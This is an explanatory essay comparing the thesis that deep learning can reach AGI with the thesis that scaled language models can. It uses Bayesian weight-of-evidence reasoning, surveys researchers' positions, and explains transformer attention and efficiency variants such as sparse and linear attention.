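# Observations that would tell apart two theses: deep learning can reach AGI, and scaled language models can reach AGI

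## What do the broad and narrow theses claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. Nearly all current AI comes from deep learning, the practice of training large neural networks on data. People often treat two claims about AGI as one, that deep learning can reach it and that scaled language models can reach it.

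The broad thesis is that known deep learning methods, in some combination of architecture, data and training goal, can reach AGI. The narrow thesis is that developers can reach AGI by continuing to scale up the recipe behind large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Someone who thinks language models won't reach AGI may still be confident that some other neural network will, so a disappointing year for language models need not be evidence against the broad thesis.

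### Neural networks, language models and AGI

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that set the strength of the connections between simple units. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, traces the idea to the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron in the late 1950s. Current models have hundreds of billions of weights, which are set automatically by training. It starts from random values, measures the network's error on some examples as a single number, the loss L, and moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Language models and most of their proposed rivals learn by this procedure, called gradient descent.

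The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a network design built on attention. At each position in a text, the network computes how relevant the other positions are and mixes in information from them accordingly. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text, and nowadays on images and other media too. At each point, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually followed. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model has left open. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how its own models' perplexity had improved and proposed the measure as a way for labs to pace development.

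After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, and an update to its weights makes whatever earned a reward more likely. At first the rewards came mostly from human ratings. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they come from an automatic check, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for mathematics. Reasoning models are language models trained, largely in this way, to work through long intermediate steps before answering. In November 2026 Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann hypothesis; Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of the proof language Lean to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz. The language-model recipe combines pretraining on human-produced material, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tool use.

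AGI has no agreed definition, and the disagreement that matters most for comparing the theses is over whether it includes physical work. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and expects it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman talks instead about all the cognitive work a person can do on a computer. Neither standard requires robots, but full automation of the economy ordinarily would, and forecasts move much later under that standard. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

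Definitions also differ in how much independence they demand. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has said, as an example, that AGI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help, which present AI cannot do. A critic objected that nearly every human would fail this test. Byrnes replied that he meant it as an illustration, not a threshold, but the exchange shows how differently two people can understand the term. The narrow thesis is easier to meet under the cognitive definition. Under that definition, a system that proves theorems and runs a business but cannot clear a table is still AGI, so a robot's clumsiness is only indirect evidence against the narrow thesis.

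### Christiano's prosaic AGI

The broad thesis comes from an idea that Paul Christiano, who later led alignment work at OpenAI, set out in November 2016. He called an AGI "prosaic" if it could replicate human behaviour without "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. He suggested, for example, that engineers might build one by combining a large neural network that reproduces fast, intuitive human thought with simple mechanisms such as attention and short- and long-term memory.

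Christiano put the chance of this at above 10%. For thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that depend on understanding how to think, and he saw no convincing reason why that had to stop before AGI. He thought that someone in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way that an AGI might work, could easily have given the same cluster of methods a 10–20% chance. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of building it within ten to twenty years (between 2026 and 2036). Safety researchers who expect a deep new insight into intelligence can wait for it before deciding how to control AGI, but Christiano argued that the insight might never come.

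He also expected reinforcement learning to produce it, because he thought any other framework would need new ideas to exceed human performance. The field first turned to language models pretrained on human text, then brought reinforcement learning back as a later stage of training. So the original notion covered a family of methods and did not single out the one that now dominates.

The definition needs a date, because any technique becomes prosaic once it stops being new. Participants in a 2025 discussion of the term half-seriously proposed adding one. For the broad thesis the natural date is the present, December 2026, and "known" can mean multilayer networks, gradient descent, and training by prediction, imitation or reward. That family would include a better memory module or a new type of layer, but not a learning rule that nobody has yet written down. A common gloss on the term also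 says that existing techniques will produce AGI "if scaled far enough". This condition moves the definition towards the narrow thesis, since a person can think that known methods suffice and still expect the successful combination to look quite unlike a bigger language model.

In a November 2026 interview, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He has recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. In a 2023 interview, which Patel also published as *Paul Christiano*, his timelines were only 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

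The new one-in-three figure should not be read as the probability that the narrow thesis is true. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano's short-term worry is that AI development "itself is increasingly automated", which rapidly increases the amount and quality of research labour. Automated researchers might scale the present approach or replace it. The same applies to the forecast by Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he moved his date for superintelligence from most of a decade away to 2030 or sooner because he expects AI to soon match the best humans at AI research. An early date is evidence of confidence that people or AI systems will find some way to reach the goal, whether or not it involves scaling language models.

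### Three hypotheses

The language-model recipe is itself a known deep learning method. If scaling it reaches AGI, then a known deep learning method reaches AGI, so the narrow thesis entails the broad one and can never be the more probable of the two. The entailment does not run the other way. That leaves three possibilities to separate:

- The narrow thesis is true: scaling the language-model recipe can reach AGI.
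- The broad-only hypothesis: deep learning can reach AGI, but scaling the language-model recipe cannot.
- The new-ideas hypothesis: neither thesis is true, and AGI needs an idea from outside known deep learning.

Suppose someone gives 45% to the narrow thesis, 35% to the broad-only hypothesis and 20% to new ideas, which puts the broad thesis at 80%. Bad results for language models might then lower the narrow thesis to 25%. If all 20 lost points go to the broad-only hypothesis, the broad thesis stays at 80%. If half of them go to new ideas, it drops to 70%. In much of the public argument about whether AI has "hit a wall", people treat doubt about language models as doubt about neural networks, without asking where the lost probability should go.

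These labels are a device for sorting views. Few authors use them, and some of the people sorted below would probably dispute their place.

Both theses also need to limit "can" to amounts of computation and data that people could actually assemble, because many methods might work with unbounded computing power. A method that can reach AGI need not be the first to do so. If a rival system reaches AGI in 2029, that alone will not prove that language models would have failed to reach it by 2032.

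### What counts as a language model

The boundary of the recipe is a matter of convention. Under one workable convention, a system counts for the narrow thesis if most of its competence comes from predicting human-produced language and media and from later training of that same model.

Today's leading models satisfy the rule. Most of what they know still comes from pretraining on human-curated data, according to the publication Transformer, while RLVR refines how they reason over it. An estimate from Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra points the same way. He discussed the state of the field with Schulman, Patel and Charlie O'Neill of the training platform Baseten in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026). According to 张's Chinese-language account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), Millidge thinks a middle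 stage of training on synthetic reasoning data already takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state after reinforcement learning. This is one researcher's figure, and it complicates the rule because synthetic data is produced by other models. The rule can still apply if those models learned from human text, though after enough generations "human-produced" would mean little.

AlphaZero, by contrast, fails the test. DeepMind's 2017 system taught itself chess and other games without studying any human games, so an AGI built on the same principle would show that deep learning can reach AGI but would not support the narrow thesis. For mixed systems, it helps to ask how much ability would remain if developers skipped the pretraining and ran every later stage from random weights. A current reasoning model would presumably keep almost none, since a random network would hardly ever produce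 a correct proof for the checker to reward.

People apply the boundary with different degrees of strictness. On a strict reading, AGI would have to come from the same kind of transformer, with the same prediction goal and the same kind of reinforcement learning, and only the amounts of computation, data and practice tasks could increase. This reading is too easy to refute, since labs alter details with every release. On a loose reading, anything that grows out of a pretrained language model qualifies, even with a new internal design or a robot body. This reading is nearly impossible to refute, because almost any AGI of the next decade will probably have a language model somewhere inside it. The competence rule falls between the two, but applying it requires judging what "most" means. Its vaguest phrase is "and media", because a great deal of video falls between a film that people shot and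 edited, which is clearly human-produced, and the sensor log of a self-driving car, which clearly is not.

A language model's weights need not stay fixed after training, because there is no clear point at which more frequent updates would turn it into another kind of machine. Companies have mostly kept the weights fixed after release, so chatting with a model changes the text it receives but not its weights. That practice is already changing. O'Neill described how the coding company Cursor evaluates the latest version of its model Composer every five hours, deploying it if it has improved on internal benchmarks and discarding it otherwise. By 张's account, all three researchers in that conversation expect the interval between new models to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour.

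A better reason to keep fixed weights out of the definition is that whether language models can keep accumulating knowledge after release is one of the main things the two sides disagree about. If "language model" meant a model with fixed weights, the sceptics would be right by definition. The first language model to learn a job the way a new employee does would then count as refuting the narrow thesis, even though it did what the thesis predicts.

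### Who holds which view

Leaders of AI companies tend to say what is coming and when, and say less about whether current methods will be enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has long predicted a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Schulman, now chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, expects AI to surpass top human experts at all computer-based cognitive work in perhaps three to four years. Both forecasts fit the narrow thesis best, because so short a period leaves little time to invent and scale up a replacement for language models, but neither strictly requires that thesis to be true. Byrnes has estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as being on a continuous path to superintelligence. He says that they agree the methods might change when asked directly, but answer every other question as if they would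 not. One researcher he might have had in mind replied that his own expectations did not depend on language models reaching superintelligence.

Hassabis said in an interview quoted by Transformer that existing techniques might "just scale up to [AGI] with some innovation", and he put the chance that "there's still one or two big ideas left" at roughly 50%. Earlier he had leaned further towards thinking that big ideas were missing. He told Big Technology that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", and in CMSWire's version of the interview he said that, if pushed, he would side with those who think scaling is not enough.

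Hassabis's 50% estimate that an idea is missing is about how much inventing remains, so it doesn't give the narrow thesis a 50% chance. The candidates he named were continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows (the context window is the stretch of text a model can take in at once) and long-term planning. Any of these might turn out to be an addition to a pretrained language model, and by the competence rule the result would then still count for the narrow thesis. Or it might require a different kind of network trained on different data, which would make it broad-only. At the same time, "with some innovation" already goes beyond what the strict reading of the narrow thesis allows. His 50% therefore covers at least two of the three hypotheses.

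Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is the clearest example of someone who accepts only the broad thesis. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said in 2025, but the alternative he is now building at his own company is also deep learning, with networks that learn to predict abstract summaries of what they observe. Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, takes a similar position, sceptical of scaling language models but quite optimistic about deep learning. He estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He also regards one of the standard objections to neural networks, that they lose old skills when they learn new ones, as "totally curable" with the ideas behind an existing training algorithm.

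The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the best-known advocate of new ideas, has argued for many years that neural networks need to be joined to symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate explicit rules and concepts. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, made a similar argument to the publication Transformer. He described a language model as "a very, very dense net" and said that, however dense it is, "there are always some small holes in it". In his view, more data and parameters shrink the holes, but inventing a really new concept means adding a node that the net did not have.

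Some experimental work relates to this position. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network that searches for short programs to explain a set of examples. It scored 13.33% on the public problems of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Combined with a purely neural system, it reached 31.53% on a contest leaderboard. The scores are low, but the solver is strikingly cheap. These results suggest that symbolic methods are cheap and useful, but they don't show that such methods are necessary. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

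Hybrids are also hard to score because language models already use symbolic tools when they write and run programs or submit proofs to a checker. Since tool use is part of the language-model recipe, a hybrid supports the new-ideas hypothesis only if its symbolic part supplies something that a language model with ordinary software could not.

Byrnes, the hardest person to place, rejects the narrow thesis outright and expects no amount of multimodal data, RLVR or surrounding software to get language models to AGI. He writes in *My AGI safety research* (2026) that the "secret sauce" of human intelligence is a large and fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that it is "different from and more powerful than LLMs". He calls the machine version brain-like AGI. He thinks language models get their power mainly from imitating what people wrote in similar situations, while brains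 get theirs from reinforcement learning and from planning with a learned model of the world.

Byrnes illustrates the difference by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual environment and no new training data. Humanity in the same position invented language, science and an economy. Byrnes doubts that the models would build anything comparable, because their new ideas would stay in the context window, which cannot grow without limit, and would never be properly absorbed into the weights. One answer is that each generation of models could train the next on what it had learned, much as human generations do. Byrnes expects such a lineage to lock in its own mistakes and get worse over time. Neither side has tested its prediction with anything like the full experiment.

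On balance, Byrnes belongs with the new-ideas hypothesis rather than broad-only. He has described the brain's algorithm as a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, one component chooses actions while another estimates how well things are going, and a model-based system plans with a learned model of its surroundings. These are textbook methods, which is a reason to call him broad-only. But he treats the cortex as proof that important insights about learning remain undiscovered, and he thinks the eventual algorithm will need so little computation that a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train it. A variation that reduced the computation needed for AGI that much would be a new idea about how intelligence works, in the sense Christiano meant to exclude. If the missing algorithm turned out to be a modest rearrangement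 of known parts, Byrnes would have been broad-only all along, but nobody could have known that from his arguments beforehand.

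## When does an observation favour one thesis over the other?

Byrnes, LeCun and the heads of the large AI companies have watched the same few years of progress, and each can honestly point to parts of it that fit their own view. But a result that fits a hypothesis gives no reason to prefer it if the result would have been just as likely were the hypothesis false. Whether an observation favours one hypothesis depends on how probable it was under each of the three: the narrow thesis, the broad-only hypothesis and the new-ideas hypothesis.

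### Likelihood ratios and weight of evidence

In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good considers a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six has probability 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so it is twice as probable under the loaded hypothesis. The number 2 is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A throw other than six has probability 2/3 if the die is loaded and 5/6 if it is fair, so the ratio is 4/5, which is slight evidence that the die is fair.

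Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of opinion:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who initially gives the die a one in five chance of being loaded puts the odds at 1 to 4. A six doubles the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of one third. A second six would make them even.

Good worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, when clerks had to combine many small clues. Adding is easier than multiplying, so they used the logarithm of the ratio, which Good calls the weight of evidence. Turing measured it in decibans. The weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 2 gives about 3 decibans, 5 gives about 7, and 10 gives exactly 10. Good thought that one deciban, a ratio of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest difference people can perceive by judgement. Plenty of evidence in arguments about AI falls below that. For example,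 a result with a probability of 0.80 under one hypothesis and 0.75 under another has a weight of about 0.3 decibans.

Weights can be added only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. Throws of a die are independent, so ten sixes in ten throws come to 30 decibans. Ten benchmark records by the same language model carry much less than ten times the weight of one, because whatever helped the model on one test probably helped it on the others.

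Misleading evidence is also normal. Turing showed that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis has an average value of 1. With a fair die, the average ratio in favour of loading is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. On average, five throws in six slightly favour the true hypothesis that the die is fair, while the sixth favours loading more strongly. So one astonishing demonstration or embarrassing failure should not decide between the two theses.

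Richards Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, offered much the same idea to analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency, mostly without the mathematics. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer explains that evidence has no diagnostic value if it fits every hypothesis equally well. A high temperature, for example, shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause it. Heuer found that analysts tend to start from a favourite explanation and collect evidence that agrees with it, without noticing that most of it agrees with the alternatives too. He recommends a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst considers each piece of evidence under every hypothesis before going on to the next.

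### A worked example

To apply Bayes' rule to three hypotheses, we multiply the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then divide each product by the sum of all three.

Suppose someone starts with probabilities of 0.4 for the narrow thesis, 0.4 for broad-only and 0.2 for new ideas. The broad thesis covers the first two, so it starts at 0.80. Over the next few years, language models keep improving at roughly their present pace. This person would have given that a probability of 0.9 if the narrow thesis is true, 0.4 if broad-only is true and 0.2 if AGI needs new ideas. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which sum to 0.56. Dividing each product by that sum gives updated probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07.

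The table gives the same calculation for two other observations. All the inputs are invented to show the method, and readers can substitute their own.

| Observation | Probability if narrow / broad-only / new ideas | Narrow afterwards | Broad-only afterwards | New ideas afterwards | Broad thesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models keep improving | 0.9 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
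| Language models stall | 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A system trained without human text matches the best language models | 0.05 / 0.3 / 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Continued improvement in language models modestly favours the narrow thesis over broad-only. The likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.4, or about 3.5 decibans, because language models could keep improving for years and still level off short of AGI.

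The stall raises the probability of the broad-only hypothesis from 0.40 to 0.56 but lowers that of the broad thesis as a whole from 0.80 to 0.67, because the narrow thesis, which made up half of the broad thesis, loses more probability than the broad-only hypothesis gains. Comparing the broad thesis directly with the new-ideas hypothesis gives the same result. The stall had a probability of 0.3 under the broad thesis, averaged over its two equal halves, and 0.6 under the new-ideas hypothesis. The ratio is one half, so the odds in favour of the broad thesis fall from 4:1 to 2:1.

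The broad thesis would have stayed at 0.80 only if the probability of the stall had also been 0.3 under the new-ideas hypothesis. People who say that a stall in language models would be no evidence against deep learning are therefore implicitly assuming roughly that number. The size of the drop also depends on the starting probabilities. Someone closer to LeCun's position might begin with 0.1 for the narrow thesis and 0.7 for broad-only. After the same stall, that person's confidence in the broad thesis would fall only from 0.80 to 0.75.

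The system trained without human text lowers the probability of the narrow thesis to 0.14 and raises that of the broad thesis to 0.97. The fall depends heavily on the 0.05 probability given to this observation if the narrow thesis is true, which is probably the most disputable number in the table. Even if scaled language models can reach AGI, other routes might easily exist as well. If the 0.05 becomes 0.2, the narrow thesis ends at 0.39, almost where it began, and the broad thesis still rises to 0.98. Such a system is therefore much safer evidence for deep learning in general than against language models.

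The absence of such a system would be weak evidence in any case. If none appears in the same few years, the probability of the narrow thesis rises only from 0.40 to 0.44 on the original figures, because nobody thought one very likely to appear.

The probabilities of improvement and of a stall don't always sum to one, because a mixed record is also possible. Under the narrow thesis they do, which leaves no room for a mixed record, though a more careful forecaster would leave some. The exact values matter less than the ratios between them, because Bayes' rule uses only the ratios. Halving every probability in one row of the table therefore doesn't change the result. I. J. Good thought that juries, doctors and detectives could often judge such a ratio more easily than either probability on its own.

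### How a proposed test can fail

Many proposed tests fail because both theses predict the result. For example, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Scott Alexander, 2026) gives a reason to expect AGI early even if language models fall short, so its early arrival would be weaker evidence for scaling than it seems. Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that if a wait has lasted n years, the chance that it lasts at least another x years is n/(n + x). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives an equally large advance a one-in-four chance of arriving within three years. An advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has the same chance of arriving within about five years.

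The rule is crude, and it estimates when the new idea will arrive, not when AGI might follow. Alexander answers the second problem by arguing that scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that the labs now have the computers ready. If he is even partly right, an early AGI is fairly probable under all three hypotheses, so the date alone is weak evidence about the method.

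Supporters can also rescue a thesis by changing what it covers. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos described a scientific research programme as a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when a prediction fails. Logic allows this because the core yields predictions only in combination with the auxiliaries, so a failed prediction shows that something in the combination is false but not which part (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*). The core of the narrow thesis is that scaling the recipe can reach AGI. Its belt includes assumptions about how much computation is enough, which practice tasks matter and what counts as a language model.

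Lakatos objected only to adjustments that people made up after the event and that led to no new discoveries. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, a Newtonian could legitimately propose an unknown planet, because astronomers could calculate where it should be and look for it. By this standard, blaming a stall on a shortage of long practice tasks is a respectable defence, provided the person also says what models should be able to do once they have had enough of them.

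The definition of "language model" is the easiest part of the belt to change, for sceptics as well as supporters. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus gives that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and credits its success to symbolic AI. The leaked source code has a 3,167-line file at its centre, which Marcus describes as largely a big if-then conditional with 486 branch points. Under the competence rule, Claude Code is still a language model with software around it, since most of its skill at programming comes from the model. Marcus did not invent the hybrid idea to explain Claude Code, but if ordinary software is enough to turn a language model into a hybrid, nearly every commercial product is already one, and none of their successes could count for the narrow thesis.

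A forecast can have the same weakness from the start. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) expected no known avenue of progress to be enough for AGI. According to a passage that readers quoted in the discussion, the missing piece might be anything from "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture" to a completely new mixture of neural and symbolic methods. On most readings of the boundary, AGI from a slight tweak would count in favour of the language-model thesis, while AGI from the new mixture might well count against it. One commenter thought gradual improvements to language models might eventually yield AGI, and pointed out that people could then call the result a new architecture, which would let both sides claim to have been right.

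Money and convenience can produce results that look like evidence about the technology. Almost no leading company has dropped language models for something else. Alexander attributes this to labs' unwillingness to risk a new paradigm while adding scale to the old one still improves results. If he is right, the companies would behave in nearly the same way whichever thesis is true, so their behaviour is only weak evidence that nothing else works. If the probability that they stay with language models is 0.90 under the narrow thesis and 0.85 under broad-only, the observation favours the narrow thesis by a quarter of a deciban.

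Secrecy has a similar effect. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, observed that the labs were publishing little of their research, so outsiders could conclude very little from a lack of public evidence that a method worked. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer discusses India's 1998 nuclear tests, which US intelligence had seen no sign of beforehand. He advises analysts to ask, before writing that there is no evidence for something, whether the evidence would be visible if it existed.

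A test may also show which method reached AGI first without showing which other methods could have. If some other kind of neural network got there first, the narrow thesis might never be resolved, because the labs would have little reason to finish the experiment with language models. And failure by a given date can't strictly refute a claim about what is possible. Copernican astronomy implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves round the Sun, but astronomers didn't detect the shift for nearly three centuries, until 1838, because it was too small for earlier instruments.

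### Can people judge progress without measuring it?

All of this assumes that people can say in advance what they expect to see. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objects to doing so too early. Bouchard lists six basic problems that research has to solve before AGI: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into nested smaller tasks), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard recommends following the research on each and judging its progress qualitatively, because turning a vague concept into a number before anyone understands it can produce a measure that looks rigorous but is wrong, such as defining happiness by how often people smile.

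Early measures of AI have often misled people in this way. In Patel's essay, written as a debate between two invented characters, the sceptic looks at random questions from MMLU, then a standard test of language models, such as who was US president when Bill Clinton was born. Models improved steadily on the test, but it at least partly measured memory for facts. Commenters on *A Bear Case* recalled that respected thinkers once supposed only a general intelligence could play chess well, until narrow programs did it. A forecaster who relied on either measure to settle the question of AGI would have been confident in a wrong answer.

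When judgement is purely qualitative, either thesis can be fitted to any result unless someone has stated its predictions beforehand. Patel makes this complaint about GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A sceptic could attribute its abilities to an enormous lookup table that would never generalise, but Patel says no sceptic had proposed that explanation in advance. Believers can likewise explain any disappointing model as one company's mistake. The two characters in Patel's essay discuss Google's Gemini Ultra, which used an estimated five times as much computation as GPT-4 and scored about the same. Neither had said what they would conclude from such a result, and the sceptic interprets it as a plateau while the believer thinks Google has not yet caught up with OpenAI's methods.

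Bouchard's list has this problem. Bouchard maintains that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems but doesn't describe what progress would look like, so a reader who disagrees has nothing definite to point to. The claim could be more precise for data efficiency, where Bouchard gives numbers. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 games between people, which Bouchard converts into about 18.5 years of continuous play. Each side could predict whether, by some date, a general system will learn an unfamiliar game of similar difficulty from as much practice as a good human player needs.

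A prediction doesn't have to be a number to be useful, as long as someone writes it down before the result. In the comments on *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis and a critic traced their disagreement to whether AI was getting better at staying on course through long and varied projects. The critic thought it was and would continue to, especially with more diverse training tasks. Ruthenis expected the training to yield agents with a fixed horizon, which developers could extend only at steeply rising cost. The critic also defined "solving" software engineering as a company being able to replace a team of engineers working under a scientist with a team of AIs. Later readers can check these predictions without a benchmark. Another commenter praised Ruthenis for writing the predictions down and asked for probabilities as well.

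Forecasting each research problem separately is a reasonable compromise, because it keeps Bouchard's attention to basic research while committing people to definite expectations. A participant in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a discussion on the same forum, proposed doing this in addition to forecasting AGI as a single event. Forecasters could also give the same advance different probabilities under different hypotheses, which they can't show with a single date for AGI.

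Written forecasts have already made some views easier to check. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published an account of what AI would be like in 2026. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) judged its predictions "frighteningly accurate". In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the sceptic Marcus counted sixteen of seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

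Both records deserve some credit, but a good record does not necessarily support the forecaster's theory. Marcus was scoring his own predictions. Many people who accept the narrow thesis also expected no AGI by the end of 2027, so a correct prediction of that kind barely distinguishes his view from theirs. For Lakatos, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, a prediction is novel only if neither the rival programmes nor conventional wisdom predict the same thing.

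### Four questions for each observation

Proposed tests of the two theses range from new network designs to household robots. The same four questions apply to all of them.

1. **What did each thesis predict beforehand?** The best answer is something that a supporter wrote down before the result, with probabilities if possible. Where no such record exists, a prediction reconstructed afterwards should carry less weight, because the person reconstructing it already knows the answer.

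2. **What result would count against each?** If a supporter of the narrow thesis would accept any successful system as a language model, or a sceptic would accept none, the observation cannot move either of them. The boundary has to be settled before the result arrives.

3. **What else could cause it?** Cost, secrecy, a company's existing investments and the choice of what to test can all produce the same observation. The more probable these make it under every hypothesis, the closer the likelihood ratio comes to 1.

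4. **By when would it show?** Suppose the narrow thesis gives some advance a 50% chance of appearing by the end of 2028, and broad-only gives it 10%. If it appears, the ratio is 5 in favour of the narrow thesis. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 2.6 decibans against. Without a date, its absence would never count at all. The date should also have a reason behind it. One commenter on *A Bear Case* expected scaling through ever-larger budgets to run out of steam around 2030, perhaps between 2028 and 2034, after which computing power could grow only about as fast as chips improve. If that is right, a failure to reach AGI by the mid-2030s would tell much more against the narrow thesis than a failure by 2027.

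## Would replacing the transformer count against the narrow thesis?

If the leading labs gave up the transformer, that usually wouldn't count against the narrow thesis. Many people use "transformer" and "language model" interchangeably, but the thesis is about a way of training networks, and other kinds of network can be trained the same way. Several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, whose weights anyone can download, have already moved some way from the 2017 transformer design.

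### Why attention gets expensive

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attention layer turns each token into three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that point, the key encodes what kind the token can supply, and the value is the information itself. In "Anna lent Ben her bike and he broke it", a trained network's query for "it" should closely match its key for "bike".

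To measure the match, the layer multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives their dot product, q · k. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, write out the standard formula for the share of attention that token t gives to token i:

share = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) ÷ (sum of exp(q_t · k_j / √d) over every token j up to t)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key. The division makes the shares sum to one. The output at token t is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share. A layer runs many such calculations, called heads, in parallel.

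Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each token with itself and every earlier token. Token N needs N comparisons, so a text of N tokens needs N(N + 1)/2. That is about 500,000 comparisons per head for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion, a million times as many, for a million tokens. Attention also takes memory, because while a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache to avoid computing them again, and the cache grows with every token. Neither the computation nor the memory mattered much for short chats, but an agent that works for hours in a large body of code can fill a window of a million tokens.

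### How developers change the network

Mixture of experts keeps the transformer's attention and changes the feed-forward block in its layers, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. Developers split this block into many small ones, called experts, and train a router that sends each token to only a few of them. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, the company's M2 model has 229.9 billion weights but uses only 9.8 billion for any one token, because the router picks 8 of the 256 experts in each layer.

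Sparse attention cuts the number of comparisons. In the version that Lai and colleagues built for MiniMax, a small extra component scores all the earlier tokens, groups them into blocks of 128 and keeps the 16 highest-scoring blocks. Ordinary attention then runs over at most 2,048 tokens, however long the text is. The scoring still covers the whole text, so its computation grows with the square of the length, but it needs much less computation than full attention. In a model with 109 billion weights, the method performed about as well as full attention and needed 28.4 times less attention computation per token at a length of a million tokens.

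Linear attention changes the formula itself. It replaces exp(q · k) with φ(q) · φ(k), where a function φ transforms the query and the key separately. The layer can then add each key and value to a running total S as they arrive, with no need to go back to them for every new query:

S_t = S_(t−1) + φ(k_t) v_tᵀ

output at t = φ(q_t)ᵀ S_t, divided by the sum of φ(q_t) · φ(k_j) over every token j up to t

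S is a matrix of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation, and the total grows only in proportion to the text's length. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that such a layer amounts to a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head in a linear layer of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has its own 128 × 128 memory matrix. Each head therefore stores 16,384 numbers whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million, which makes linear layers efficient but also prone to losing exact details from far back. State-space layers, which come from control theory, work similarly, using a learned linear rule to update a fixed-size state at each token.

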